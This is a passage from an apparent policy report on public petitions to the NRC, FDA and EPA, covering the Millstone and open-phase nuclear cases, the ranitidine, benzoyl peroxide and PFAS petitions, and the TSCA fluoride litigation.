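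An older count appears to show much more success. It came out of a dispute over two safety orders the NRC issued after Fukushima. Pilgrim Watch, a citizens' group in Massachusetts, wanted a hearing on the orders. NRC staff and Entergy, a plant operator, opposed the hearing, relying on an earlier ruling that pointed to section 2.206 as an alternative. In May 2012 the Atomic Safety and Licensing Board, a panel of NRC judges, asked the staff how often a petition had won the "substantive relief" it sought.

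The staff reviewed 387 Director's Decisions issued since 1975 and listed 142, or 37 percent, in which they had granted any part of a petition, taken some action because of it or already acted. The list therefore cannot show that more than a third of petitions led to new action. The Atomic Safety and Licensing Board's *Memorandum and Order* of June 2012 rejected the list as an answer to a different question. The staff had granted only two petitions in full. One, about the Diablo Canyon plant in California, concerned competition law and resulted in an instruction to the operator to file a report.

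The 2012 and 2017 figures differ mainly because they count different results. The inspector general counted orders, the strongest step the NRC can take, while the staff's list included letters and requests for information. The directive describes a petition as granted in part even when the NRC takes a different action from the one requested. The inspector general also started from all petitions filed, while the staff started from Director's Decisions, which exclude petitions that a board refused to accept. The earlier figure covers 37 years and the later one only four.

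Entergy picked four of the 142 decisions as examples of real relief, and Pilgrim Watch (2012) disputed all of them. In one, the petitioner asked the NRC to fine the US Army for possessing depleted uranium without a licence and to spend the money on cleaning up the sites. The NRC agreed that the Army had broken the rules and issued a notice of violation, but did not fine it. In another, petitioners asked the NRC to suspend the licence of the Shearon Harris plant in North Carolina until it met fire safety rules. The staff planned a general letter to the industry and left the operator to assess its own compliance. These are an opponent's summaries, but they show how the staff could count a decision as a partial success when the petitioner saw it as a defeat.

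Entergy also argued that frequent success would be alarming, because it would mean the NRC's ordinary inspections were missing serious faults. That is a fair point, so a low success rate does not prove the process is failing. A better test would be how often denied petitions later turned out to be right, which neither count measures.

### Spent fuel at Millstone

In 1992 George Galatis, a senior engineer at Northeast Utilities, found a problem with how the company refuelled Unit 1, one of its three reactors at the Millstone plant in Connecticut. Used fuel stays hot after it leaves a reactor, so operators keep it in a deep pool with its own cooling system. The plant's safety analysis assumed that a normal refuelling would move about a third of the fuel into the pool. Millstone routinely moved all of it, which put a much greater heat load on the cooling system. Time magazine later reported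 that crews had sometimes started moving fuel only 65 hours after shutdown, when they should have waited 250.

Galatis spent about three years raising the matter inside the company. On 21 August 1995 he and We the People, a group that supported nuclear whistleblowers, petitioned the NRC to suspend the Unit 1 licence.

NRC inspectors knew that Millstone was moving all its fuel, but they had not recognised that this conflicted with the safety analysis. Galatis had worked with the plant's technical documents, so he could explain in his petition why the practice broke the rules.

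Unit 1 shut down for refuelling in November 1995. In December the NRC required Northeast Utilities to show, before restarting it, that the plant would operate within the terms of its licence. Time put Galatis on its cover in March 1996, and by the end of that month all three reactors were out of service. The NRC later ordered an independent check of the company's repairs before any restart, and in December 1997 it proposed a fine of $2.1 million for violations across the site. Unit 3 restarted in 1998 and Unit 2 in 1999, but Unit 1 never restarted.

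The petition was an important cause of these events, but not the only one. Inspectors found many other faults once they looked harder at Millstone, and press coverage put pressure on the agency. The NRC did not issue even a partial Director's Decision until December 1996, after it had taken several of its main steps through ordinary oversight. Millstone shows why successes are hard to count. Few petitions have had larger consequences, but a count of orders granted to petitioners could miss this one.

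### A petition from the regulator's own engineers

A nuclear plant draws electricity from the grid to run its safety equipment, usually through three conductors, or phases. If one of them breaks, the plant has an "open phase condition". The other two still supply power, so the plant's protective relays may not detect the fault or switch the equipment to the emergency diesel generators. The unbalanced supply can damage the cooling pumps' motors or make them shut off.

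This happened at Unit 2 of the Byron plant in Illinois on 30 January 2012, after an insulator failed in the switchyard. The reactor shut down, but the safety equipment stayed connected to the faulty supply for about eight minutes, until operators diagnosed the fault and disconnected it by hand. Many other plants had the same weakness, and in July the NRC sent a bulletin asking the country's reactor operators how their plants would cope with the same fault.

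On 19 February 2016, seven NRC electrical engineers, acting as private citizens, petitioned their own employer to order operators to correct the weakness promptly or shut down their reactors. By then the fault had been public for four years. The petition revealed that specialists inside the agency thought its response was inadequate. The NRC has internal procedures for staff who disagree with a decision, but a petition was more likely to make the agency answer publicly.

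The agency did not order a shutdown. The industry had begun a voluntary programme in 2013 to install equipment that detects an open phase, and in 2017 the commissioners chose to rely on it, with NRC staff checking the work. This was defensible because operators now knew what to look for and the repairs were under way. The engineers objected that reactors were running in the meantime with a known flaw in a system that the rules required to work.

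The petitioners also filed during the period covered by the inspector general's audit, when no petition led to an order. They had expertise, access to the agency's records and a real event to cite. Better evidence would probably not have helped, because they and the NRC agreed that the fault existed but disagreed about how urgently the industry had to fix it.

### Court review

In *Florida Power & Light v. Lorion* (1985), the Supreme Court held that a challenge to a denied section 2.206 petition goes directly to a federal appeals court, even when the NRC has held no hearing. An appeals court can work from the agency's written record, so a trial court would only add a stage. The case began when Joette Lorion wrote to the NRC about safety at the Turkey Point plant in Florida and asked it to suspend a reactor's licence. The agency treated her letter as a section 2.206 petition and denied it.

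The justices did not decide whether Lorion was entitled to any review. On the same day, they issued *Heckler v. Chaney*, which set a presumption that courts may not review an agency's refusal to enforce, and they left the lower court to decide how that ruling affected her case.

*Riverkeeper v. Collins* (2004) shows how that presumption works. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the environmental group Riverkeeper asked the NRC to shut down the Indian Point plant, north of New York City, until it had stronger protection against terrorism. The NRC denied the petition, and the federal appeals court in New York dismissed the group's challenge. Riverkeeper argued that the law requires the NRC to ensure adequate protection of public health and safety. The court thought this duty too general for judges to use in deciding when the agency must act against a particular plant. It also found no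 sign that the NRC had abandoned its responsibilities, since the agency had ordered security improvements across the industry after the attacks.

A petitioner can therefore identify the right court and still have nothing to argue there. Petitioners also cannot appeal to the commissioners, so the office director whose staff reviewed the petition usually makes the final decision.

### Recent rule changes and open petitions

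In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which required the NRC to carry out a "wholesale revision" of its regulations. Several of the resulting rules amend Part 2 of Title 10, which contains section 2.206, but their published descriptions list no change to the right to petition.

The first came in November 2025 and removed selected provisions on hearings, claims against the government and the treatment of confidential information, according to a law firm's summary, Morgan Lewis' *NRC Issues Final Rule Revising Certain Rules of Practice* (2025). The NRC's *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026), issued in April, covers hearings the agency must hold before granting certain licences.

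A larger rule change concerns hearings in which outsiders contest a licence. The NRC proposed it in March in *Streamlining Contested Adjudications in Licensing Proceedings* (2026) and published the final version on 3 November 2026. The National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* reports that the rule sets strict deadlines and creates three hearing tracks, none of which applies to enforcement proceedings. The rule covers proceedings announced from 3 December 2026. It could affect petitions indirectly, because people who run out of time to raise a concern in a licensing hearing may turn to section 2.206 instead.

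Another proposal could still change Part 2. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* describes a 553-page package, issued on 1 July 2026, that covers reactor licensing, siting and safety oversight. The NRC's chairman said he hoped to put a final version to the commissioners around the end of the year or early in 2027.

The NRC's *2.206 Petition Documents* page, last updated in July 2025, lists two petitions under consideration. Beyond Nuclear and two Michigan groups filed one against Holtec, which owns the Palisades plant in Michigan. San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, Friends of the Earth and the Environmental Working Group filed the other, about both reactors at Diablo Canyon.

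## Drugs: an outside laboratory's tests and the FDA's answers

Anyone can buy a packet of tablets and have a laboratory test it, which a member of the public cannot do with a reactor. Some petitions to the FDA, which regulates medicines and most food in the United States, rely on such tests. The petitioner may then know something that neither the manufacturer nor the FDA has published, and the FDA has to decide how far to trust a measurement it did not make.

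### How a citizen petition works

The *Citizen petition* section of the Code of Federal Regulations, 21 CFR 10.30, lets any person, American or not, ask the FDA to issue, amend or revoke a regulation or order, or to "take or refrain from taking any other form of administrative action". The petitioner must give the action she wants, her factual and legal grounds, and her name, address and telephone number. If she wants a new regulation, she must also supply its exact wording.

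She must then certify that the petition includes everything she relies on and representative data she knows of that count against the petition. The certification matters most when the petitioner ran the tests herself, because nobody else knows which results she might have left out.

FDA staff give the petition a number and open a docket, a public file where anyone may comment. A petitioner who wants to keep part of her material confidential can send a redacted second copy by post, but her name still goes on the FDA's list of petitions. The NRC offers petitioners less confidentiality, since it handles secret requests outside its petition process.

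The FDA must respond within 180 days of receiving the petition. It can approve or deny the request, or dismiss it if events have made it pointless. It can also send a tentative response explaining why it has not reached a decision, for example because it has other priorities or needs more information. A tentative response meets the 180-day deadline, and section 10.30 sets no deadline for the final answer.

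The FDA files its final decision in the docket and must base it on the record there, so a petitioner who later finds better evidence has to file a new petition.

In February 2021 the Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, asked the FDA to limit the opiates that contaminate poppy seeds. The FDA (2025) refused nearly four years later, saying that it knew too little about how growers and processors could reduce the contamination and that its food programme was short of resources. It also noted that the group had proposed neither the wording of a regulation nor a specific limit.

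### Whether a petitioner can ask for enforcement

The FDA has told several petitioners that they cannot use this procedure to request enforcement. It cites paragraph (k) of section 10.30, which is quite narrow. The paragraph excludes referring a matter to a US attorney, the federal government's lawyer in a district, to start enforcement in court, and related correspondence. It also excludes informal requests in routine letters to the agency. It does not mention recalls, inspections, laboratory tests or public warnings.

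The consumer group had also asked the FDA to test imported poppy seeds. The FDA replied that paragraph (k) ruled out this request insofar as it sought a step towards enforcement, because "administrative action" does not include enforcement actions. But the definition it cited, in 21 CFR 10.3(a), covers every act or failure to act in administering a law, except a referral to a US attorney or an act in preparation for one. The FDA could argue that testing imports is preparation for a referral. That reasoning would exclude almost any investigation from the petition procedure, even one that ended in a voluntary recall.

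Other petitioners have had similar replies. In September 2002 Paddock, a Minneapolis company, asked the FDA to demand that three other companies recall skin products that Paddock said were unapproved. Pink Sheet (2010), a trade publication, reported the FDA's refusal nearly eight years later. Janet Woodcock, who headed the FDA's drug centre, had written that requests for enforcement were outside the scope of the petition procedure, but she did not say what procedure Paddock should have used.

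In August 2021 the law firm Labaton Sucharow alleged that research behind simufilam, Cassava Sciences' experimental drug for Alzheimer's disease, showed signs of data manipulation. It asked the FDA to halt two clinical trials and audit the company's research. The FDA denied the petition in February 2022 without deciding whether the allegations were true (Gaffney, 2022, *Want an investigation into data irregularities?*). The agency said that "an investigation is not an administrative action" and that this one would require facts beyond the existing record. It also said that a public answer could reveal legally confidential information about an unapproved drug.

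Nobody outside the trials could buy simufilam and test it, so the evidence that would have settled the matter was in the company's files and perhaps the FDA's. The FDA wrote that it took the issues seriously and that its letter was not a decision on whether to act, so it may have investigated anyway, but the petition gave the law firm no right to find out.

Yet in April 2020 the FDA granted a request from Emery Pharma, a California laboratory, for both a recall and an investigation of ranitidine, in a reply that Woodcock herself signed. The FDA had already decided to act by then. Paragraph (k) seems to give the FDA a way to avoid discussing the merits, rather than set a fixed limit on what people may ask. A petitioner would struggle to challenge its use in court, because *Heckler v. Chaney*, which concerned an FDA refusal, makes most decisions not to enforce unreviewable.

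### Ranitidine and the heat of the oven

Ranitidine, sold as Zantac and under many other names, reduces stomach acid. Valisure, an online pharmacy and laboratory in New Haven, Connecticut, tested every batch of medicine it dispensed. It found that ranitidine contained N-nitrosodimethylamine (NDMA), a chemical that probably causes cancer in humans. The FDA had set a limit of 96 nanograms of NDMA a day.

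Valisure (2019) said on its website that it first told the FDA about the problem in June 2019. The FDA received Valisure's citizen petition on 13 September and issued its first public statement on the subject the same day. The agency's inquiry had begun during the summer, so the private warning may have been enough to start it, but the public heard nothing for about three months.

Valisure (2019) petitioned the FDA to request a recall of all ranitidine, investigate the drug and inform the public. It reported more than 2.4 million nanograms of NDMA per tablet in every product it tested, over 25,000 times the daily limit. It used a method the FDA had published for detecting NDMA in certain blood pressure drugs. The laboratory heated each sample to 130 °C for 15 minutes in a sealed container and measured the NDMA in the vapour. According to Valisure, the ranitidine molecule contains both of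 the chemical groups that combine to make NDMA, so the heating could itself produce NDMA.

Valisure suspected this and disclosed it in the petition. It developed a second method that kept samples at 37 °C, roughly body temperature, and found no NDMA when it tested a tablet alone or in simulated stomach fluid. NDMA appeared only when Valisure added large amounts of nitrite, which is found in processed meat. The certification rule seems to have worked well here, because a careful reader could see the weakness of the main result from the petition itself. The negative results were also inconclusive, because Valisure had validated the cooler method only down to 100 nanograms, slightly above the FDA's daily limit.

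On 2 October 2019 the FDA announced that its published method was unsuitable for ranitidine because it heats the sample, which generates NDMA. The agency recommended a method that does not use heat, and asked manufacturers to test their own products and send in samples. It eventually tested about 180 samples itself.

| Laboratory | Conditions | NDMA per 150 mg of ranitidine |
|---|---|---|
| Valisure | Heated to 130 °C | 2.4 to 3.3 million ng |
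| Valisure | 37 °C, no added nitrite | None detected |
| Valisure | 37 °C, stomach fluid with 25 millimoles of nitrite per litre | 23,600 ng |
| Valisure | 37 °C, stomach fluid with 50 millimoles of nitrite per litre | 304,500 ng |
| FDA | No raised temperature | About 2 to 446 ng |

The last row converts the FDA's range of 0.013 to 2.97 parts per million into nanograms. Valisure's lowest result from the oven was more than 5,000 times the FDA's highest. Valisure had greatly overstated the amount of NDMA in the tablets, but it was right that many of them contained too much. In the FDA's tests, 46 samples from 12 companies exceeded the limit.

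Manufacturers began recalling ranitidine in September 2019, and more recalls followed over the next five months. At first, the FDA asked companies to recall only products that failed a test. In November it told consumers that the NDMA levels it had found were similar to those in grilled and smoked meat.

The FDA changed its view when it looked at what happened to the drug in storage. In January 2020 Emery Pharma (2020) filed its own petition, in which it acknowledged the FDA's criticism of Valisure's method. Emery had preliminary evidence that heat made ranitidine unstable, and it asked for stability tests, temperature-controlled transport and a recall.

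The FDA (2020) answered Emery on 1 April, after 90 days. It had found that NDMA rose in one batch over five months at room temperature. It also found elevated levels in every product after two weeks under standard accelerated conditions, which use heat and humidity to imitate ageing (40 °C and 75 percent humidity in one test). The agency was "no longer confident" that any ranitidine product would remain stable until its expiry date.

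The FDA granted Emery's requests for a recall, an investigation, a public warning and stability tests by manufacturers. It denied four others, on disposal, transport, labelling and prescription-only sale, mostly because ranitidine was leaving the market anyway. The same day, it asked every company selling the drug in the United States to withdraw it immediately. The FDA could only request this because it has no legal power to order a drug recall, with a few exceptions that did not apply here. Companies could return to the market if they showed that they could control NDMA.

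The request came 201 days after the FDA received Valisure's petition. That was fast compared with the car and nuclear petitions, especially because the agency had to develop a new test and store samples for months.

Valisure had also claimed that ranitidine produced NDMA inside the body, but later research has mostly contradicted this. The amount of NDMA formed depends heavily on how much nitrite the stomach contains. RAPS, a society for specialists in drug regulation, described a laboratory study in which 150 mg of ranitidine in simulated stomach fluid produced 947 nanograms of NDMA at a nitrite level of 1 millimole per litre, and 320,000 nanograms at 50 millimoles per litre. Valisure's chief executive, David Light, cited new research to support the company's claim in *Scientific Studies Show Ranitidine Associated With Carcinogen Formation And Variations In Cancer Diagnoses*.

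FDA scientists disagreed. *In Vitro Analysis of N-Nitrosodimethylamine (NDMA) Formation From Ranitidine Under Simulated Gastrointestinal Conditions* (Gao, Karfunkle and colleagues, 2021) reported that NDMA did not form when tablets were put in simulated stomach fluid with realistic levels of acidity and nitrite. *FDA studies* (Oakes, 2021) reported that a second FDA-led study also found no sign of NDMA forming after people took the drug. These results weaken part of Valisure's case, but they do not affect the FDA's reason for the withdrawal, which was how the drug changed during storage.

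### Benzoyl peroxide and a less serious result

Valisure (2024) petitioned the FDA on 5 March 2024 about benzoyl peroxide, an ingredient in many acne treatments. Benzoyl peroxide can break down into benzene, which causes cancer in humans. In its guidance, the FDA says manufacturers should not use benzene to make drugs, and limits it to 2 parts per million where they cannot avoid it. Valisure again asked for a recall and an investigation, and also for new guidance on benzene.

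This time Valisure paid more attention to storage. It cited the FDA's own reason for withdrawing ranitidine, which was that NDMA increased at temperatures the drug might be exposed to during distribution or handling by consumers. Valisure had kept acne products at 37, 50 and 70 °C, and reported that they could form hundreds of times the permitted level of benzene. It had also detected benzene in the air around an unopened product, so measuring only the cream might understate exposure.

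The FDA ran its own tests and announced the results in March 2025. Rachel Turow reports in *FDA Contradicts Benzene Class Actions, Highlighting Risks of Third-Party Lab Testing* that more than 90 percent of the 95 products had undetectable or extremely low levels of benzene. Six had elevated levels, and their manufacturers agreed to recall them. The FDA said that even people who had used those products daily for decades would have a very low risk of cancer from the benzene in them.

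In an article published by the law firm Skadden, Turow treated the announcement as a rebuke and thought it might foreshadow a denial of the petition, which the FDA had not yet decided. The results contradict the impression that dangerous amounts of benzene are common in acne products. They bear less directly on Valisure's claim about warm storage, because a cream that contains almost no benzene when a laboratory opens it might still produce some after a few weeks in a hot car. However, few people store acne cream at 70 °C, so results from that temperature are weak evidence about ordinary use.

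The FDA did find six products that consumers were better off not using. Neither their manufacturers nor the FDA had announced the problem before Valisure petitioned, so the petition had some value even though the general alarm was excessive.

### Repeating an outsider's test

For both petitions, Valisure bought products that were already on sale and tested them, so it could detect a hazard without inside information, even one that manufacturers had not disclosed and might not have known about. The petitioners who wrote about Teslas lacked this advantage because the manufacturer held most of the crash logs. The FDA could also check Valisure's claims by buying the same products, testing them with a different method and comparing the results.

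However, the FDA would have been wrong to repeat the test exactly. Heating ranitidine to 130 °C would have reproduced Valisure's very high NDMA readings without showing how much NDMA patients swallowed. A regulator has to check that the test method does not create the hazard and that the conditions resemble real storage and use. It also needs enough samples to tell whether a problem is limited to one batch or affects the drug in general. Disputes over outside tests of AI models raise some of the same problems. For ranitidine, the most useful evidence came from a test that Valisure had not run, which tracked the drug over months at room temperature.

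In its announcement about benzoyl peroxide, the FDA also warned that third-party laboratories using unvalidated methods can report far more contamination than a product contains, which can confuse consumers. Valisure had defended its methods in the 2024 petition. It holds an international accreditation for chemical testing, and said that where standard methods exist from the United States Pharmacopeia, which sets quality standards for medicines, it uses them. Otherwise it validates its own, because manufacturers' methods are usually secret. It also said its approach largely matched the FDA's own programme for sampling drugs.

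The defence is reasonable but limited. Accreditation is evidence that a laboratory measures competently, but it cannot show that its test conditions are relevant. Valisure's first ranitidine results were misleading even though they came from an accredited laboratory using an FDA method.

Critics can also point to Valisure's commercial interests. In both petitions, it asked the FDA to require independent chemical testing of medicines by regulation, which would probably create business for laboratories like its own. In the 2024 petition, it said its mission includes serving large drug buyers such as the military health system. In 2019, though, the company acted against its immediate interest when it stopped selling ranitidine and did not expect a refund for its stock.

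Lawyers also have an interest. Plaintiffs filed the first class actions over benzoyl peroxide in the same month as the petition, and Turow counts 35 putative class actions (cases that plaintiffs want to bring on behalf of all buyers) in ten court districts. Many complaints use the petition's scientific arguments. The plaintiffs generally claim that they would have paid less or bought something else, so they do not have to prove that benzene made anyone ill. A public petition can supply evidence for such cases before the FDA has checked it, and a manufacturer may face years of litigation over a result that the FDA later rejects.

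We can't infer from the number of lawsuits whether Valisure's measurements were right or whether it filed to help the plaintiffs. Turow's article itself advises manufacturers on limiting their exposure to such claims. The FDA's own test results are much better evidence about the products than either side's motives.

Valisure answers its critics mainly by pointing to its record. *A Track Record of Action* lists its petitions about hand sanitisers, sunscreens, body sprays and a diabetes drug, and names recalls that followed several of them. Valisure found benzene in 27 percent of 294 batches of sunscreen, and Johnson & Johnson and Coppertone later recalled products. The company also says that scientific journals have published its work on benzoyl peroxide. Valisure selected these successes itself, and a recall after a petition does not prove that the petition caused it. Still, several manufacturers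 removed products after Valisure reported contamination, which would be surprising if its tests were simply unreliable.

### What a lawsuit over delay can obtain

The FDA tested ranitidine and benzoyl peroxide without pressure from a court. Petitioners who get no answer can sue for unreasonable delay under 5 U.S.C. 706(1), and a dispute over contaminated food shows how much they can gain.

PFAS are a large family of industrial chemicals, some of which may harm health. On 1 November 2023 an environmental group in Arizona, a German agricultural consultant and a North Carolina law firm petitioned the FDA to set enforceable limits on PFAS in certain foods. They later sued in a federal court in Arizona, claiming the agency had taken too long.

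In May 2025, while the case was under way, the petitioners asked the FDA to consider more PFAS chemicals and to set action levels as well. The agency sets action levels through guidance, whereas the limits in the original petition would have required a regulation. The law firm Dechert reports that the FDA cited this change, along with staff cuts and furloughs, when it asked the court at the end of the year for more time, until June 2026. The petitioners opposed any further delay, although their amendment was one of the FDA's better reasons for requesting it.

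The FDA denied the petition on 17 June 2026, 959 days after it was filed, which is more than five times the 180-day period. According to Dechert (2026), the agency said the petitioners had not provided enough evidence for the limits they wanted, because the data and methods for studying PFAS were "in flux". The next day the FDA announced plans to set limits for some PFAS in bottled water, and it has two years to do so.

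The FDA denied the petition after more than two and a half years. The denial ended the dispute over delay, since the court could no longer order the agency to make a decision it had already made. The lawsuit probably helped produce that decision but could not determine its outcome.

The denial gave the petitioners a decision to challenge, and on 1 July the judge allowed them to file a new complaint by 3 August claiming that it was unlawful. Because they had asked for a regulation, *Heckler* does not bar the claim as it might if they had asked the FDA to seize contaminated food. They still face the deferential review that the Supreme Court described in the greenhouse gas case. The EPA had also cited scientific uncertainty in that case, and the Court held that uncertainty was not enough unless it was too great for a reasoned judgment. Whether the FDA's refusal is upheld may therefore depend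 on whether "in flux" means that degree of uncertainty. If the petitioners win, the court will most likely send the petition back to the FDA for another decision.

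## Chemicals: a petition backed by a right to sue

People who petition the EPA to act on an industrial chemical can win more in court than the groups that sued the FDA over PFAS in food, which could hope for little more than another decision from the FDA. Under section 21 of the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 (TSCA), the main American law on industrial chemicals, a judge can hear the evidence afresh and order the EPA to begin the rulemaking it refused.

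### What a petitioner can ask for

Under Section 21 (15 U.S.C. 2620), any person can petition the EPA to issue, amend or repeal a rule that requires companies to test a chemical, restricts its manufacture or use, or requires companies to report information about it. Petitioners can also ask for a testing order or for certain orders on new chemicals. The petition must set out the facts that make the rule or order necessary.

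Most section 21 petitions request rulemaking. Section 21 does not let a petitioner ask the EPA to inspect a factory or fine its owner, although a separate section lets people sue violators after 60 days' notice. A petitioner can request a testing order aimed at one company. In October 2020, six groups asked the EPA to make Chemours pay for tests on 54 chemicals from its plant in Fayetteville, North Carolina. The EPA also reads section 21 as excluding procedural rules. According to the National Law Review, the agency told one petitioner who wanted such a rule that it would treat the request as an ordinary petition under the Administrative Procedure Act.

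### Ninety days, then a judge

The EPA must grant or deny a petition within 90 days. If it grants the petition, it must promptly begin the proceeding. If it denies the petition, it must publish its reasons in the Federal Register. The petitioner can sue in a federal district court within 60 days of a denial or, if the EPA does not answer, within 60 days of the end of the 90-day period.

The EPA can be sued if it answers a petition late, while NHTSA faces no consequence. The EPA's decision dates reflect this difference. The agency's list of petitions, *TSCA Section 21*, shows at least nine decisions on the 89th of the 90 days allowed, and others only a few days late.

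In court, the petitioner may be entitled to de novo review, in which the court decides the matter afresh. She must prove her case by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that it is more likely true than not. The required showing depends on her request.

| Request | What the petitioner must prove |
|---|---|
| A new testing rule or order, or an order on a new chemical under section 5(e) | The EPA has too little information to evaluate the chemical, and the chemical either may present an unreasonable risk or involves substantial release or human exposure |
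| A new rule restricting a chemical or requiring reports about it, or an order on a new chemical under section 5(f) | The chemical presents an unreasonable risk, leaving aside costs and other factors unrelated to risk |
| A change to an existing rule | No de novo review; the court examines the EPA's decision on the agency's record, with some deference |

The last row reflects the wording of the act, which provides de novo review only for petitions "to issue" a rule or order. LexBlog explains the distinction in its account of an asbestos dispute in which a campaign group had asked the EPA to amend its existing reporting rule. A petitioner who has a choice should therefore ask for a new rule.

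If the petitioner proves her case, the court "shall" order the EPA to begin the action she requested. The *Heckler v. Chaney* presumption against reviewing an agency's refusal to enforce does not protect the EPA, because Congress has told the courts what to decide. A judge can let the EPA postpone the action only if the agency lacks the resources and is already dealing with greater risks. The judge can also award the costs of lawyers and expert witnesses.

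### How often the EPA grants petitions

The EPA list has 41 entries from September 2007 to early 2026, or about two a year. Of the 34 petitions with a clear decision, the agency denied or refused 27 and granted seven, or about one in five, at least in part. Petitioners withdrew five others, and the list gives no clear outcome for the remaining two.

All five withdrawn petitions dated from 2025 and asked for changes to existing rules. Most came from chemical companies or their trade groups.

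One of the seven petitions granted was about Chemours. The EPA denied it in January 2021, then reconsidered and granted it after a change of administration. Neither the chemicals nor the petition had changed much between the two decisions, and the agency said it reconsidered because of new policy priorities. The first test orders under its plan were to provide data on 30 of the 54 chemicals.

The EPA's reasons for denying petitions vary. When Washington State asked for action on toxic compounds called PCBs in consumer products, the agency said it shared the state's concerns but denied the petition as insufficiently specific (EPA, 2024). In other cases it said that it had no authority over the product, as with bullets and cigarettes, or that another programme was already dealing with the problem. Some of these denials would have been hard to overturn even in a de novo proceeding, since a judge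 cannot expand the EPA's authority.

### The fluoride case

American water suppliers add fluoride to drinking water to prevent tooth decay. The federal health department recommends 0.7 milligrams per litre (mg/L), and the EPA's legal limit is 4.0 mg/L. On 23 November 2016 the EPA received a petition from Food & Water Watch, the Fluoride Action Network and four other groups. They argued that fluoride harms the developing brain and asked the EPA to ban its addition to drinking water. The EPA denied the petition 86 days later, on 17 February 2017, because it thought the groups had not shown an unreasonable risk.

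Several of the groups and some individuals sued in a federal court in northern California, where Judge Edward Chen held a trial without a jury in 2020. According to the Ninth Circuit's later appeal decision, *Food & Water Watch v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2026), the parties had agreed not to present an unfinished review of fluoride research by the National Toxicology Program (NTP), a federal research body, but Chen wanted to see it. After the trial, he paused the case for a year and a half without ruling, to wait for the review and other new studies.

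Both sides then agreed that the judge should restart the case and decide it on the evidence he had already heard. He restarted it but refused to rule without the National Toxicology Program's work, and he held a second trial. The program issued its final report in August 2024.

Chen ruled for the petitioners on 24 September 2024, finding that fluoridation at 0.7 mg/L poses an unreasonable risk of reduced IQ in children. He did not claim to be certain that fluoridated water causes harm, because the act requires only proof of an unreasonable risk (Bergeson, Engler and colleagues, 2026, *Appellate Court Vacates and Remands District Court Decision in TSCA Fluoride Case*). He left the EPA to choose its response but said it could not ignore the risk.

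The evidence was weakest on dose. According to Beveridge & Diamond's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Order Requiring EPA to Regulate Fluoridation of Drinking Water*, the NTP had linked lower IQ to "higher levels" of fluoride and called for more research on the levels typical of American water. Chen reasoned that the margin between those levels was too small to be safe. Regulators often allow such a margin when they set limits, but experts can differ on how large it should be. The law firm also notes that no court had previously ordered the EPA to begin a rule restricting a chemical after the agency had denied a section 21 petition.

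### What the appeals court decided

The EPA appealed on 17 January 2025, three days before President Trump took office, and his administration continued the appeal. The agency's opening brief, summarised in Mondaq's *Trump EPA Seeks Reversal of Ruling That Typical Levels of Drinking Water*, made legal objections and did not ask the court to review Chen's scientific findings.

On 21 May 2026 three judges of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, set aside Chen's ruling. They held that he had broken the principle of party presentation, under which the parties choose the issues and evidence and the judge acts as a neutral arbiter. They wrote that his court had "effectively provided its own factual presentation". The petitioners argued that the principle only stops judges from raising new legal issues, and that Chen had raised none, but the panel applied it to facts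 as well. It ordered him to decide the case again "based solely on the first trial record".

The judges did not say whether fluoride at 0.7 mg/L is dangerous. They also left two of the EPA's other objections unresolved.

The EPA had argued that petitioners may rely in court only on evidence they first put to the agency. The panel found no error in this case because both sides had introduced new evidence at the first trial, but it did not say what the rule would be in other cases. The rule matters to someone who suspects an undisclosed hazard, because she may get her best evidence only through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can demand documents from the other. If she could use only what she had when she filed her petition, a right to a fresh decision would be worth much less to her.

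The EPA's other objection was that the plaintiffs lacked standing. It said the only relevant plaintiff lived where the water naturally contains fluoride, so ending fluoridation would not help her. Bloomberg Law's *EPA Argues to Overturn Order to Regulate Fluoride in Tap Water* (2026) reports that at the March hearing, the agency's lawyers asked the judges to take judicial notice of new evidence, meaning to accept it as fact without further proof. The panel left that request to Chen.

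The decision is unpublished, so it sets no precedent, as Borst (2026) points out in *Court overturns landmark fluoride ruling, sides with EPA*. Other judges may still read it as a warning against waiting for better science when the parties want a ruling.

### After the appeal

Chen does not appear to have ruled again. In August the petitioners' lawyers told the Supreme Court that they had asked the Ninth Circuit to clarify what evidence on standing Chen may consider (Connett and Reeves, 2026, *Application for an Extension of Time to File a Writ of Certiorari*). Justice Kagan gave them until 18 October to seek review (U.S. Supreme Court, 2026, docket for *Food & Water Watch v. Environmental Protection Agency*).

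The petitioners have also asked the Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, according to *Appeals Court Was Wrong to Throw Out Landmark Water Fluoridation Ruling*, a piece by tdefender in a newsletter sympathetic to them. They argue that the EPA never made the party presentation argument before Chen, and that the agency itself had called the NTP review "indisputably central" to the case. If that quotation is fair, Chen does not seem to have imposed the review on unwilling parties. But the EPA later agreed that he should rule without it, and the panel relied heavily on that agreement.

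Utah and Florida banned fluoridation in 2025 without waiting for the courts. The EPA is reviewing the science under a different law, the Safe Drinking Water Act, and has released a protocol for assessing fluoride's toxicity, according to Water Online's *EPA Hits Key Milestone In Expedited Review Of Fluoride*. Beveridge & Diamond expect that the EPA may try to move the whole matter to its water office if Chen rules for the petitioners again.

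### Whether judges should decide

The main argument for de novo review is that the agency cannot simply decline a petition, as NHTSA and the NRC usually can. The EPA had to defend its view of fluoride at two trials and lost on the evidence. Even if the petitioners eventually lose, a court will have considered the danger itself, which no court did in the car and nuclear cases.

Critics object that the process takes too long. Ten years after the petition, the EPA is still not under any order to act. Chen's decision to wait explains much of this delay, since a ruling soon after the 2020 trial would have come about four years after the petition. That is still slow, but the Jeep petitioners waited almost as long for a partial recall. Oddly, the remedy for the delay means that Chen must now judge a present risk on evidence from 2020.

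Another objection is that a generalist judge should not settle a scientific dispute. In a letter with other health organisations, the American Dental Association (2025) said the ruling reflected a "fundamental misunderstanding" of the research. ADA News' *US Court of Appeals overturns lower court order in EPA fluoride case* (2026) adds that the association's brief faulted Chen for giving too little consideration to the reduction in dental disease. That complaint is partly about the statute, which tells the judge to ignore "nonrisk factors". It is debatable whether a health benefit is such a factor, since tooth decay is also a risk to health. The EPA's silence about the science on appeal does not show that Chen was right, since by then the Health Secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., opposed fluoridation.

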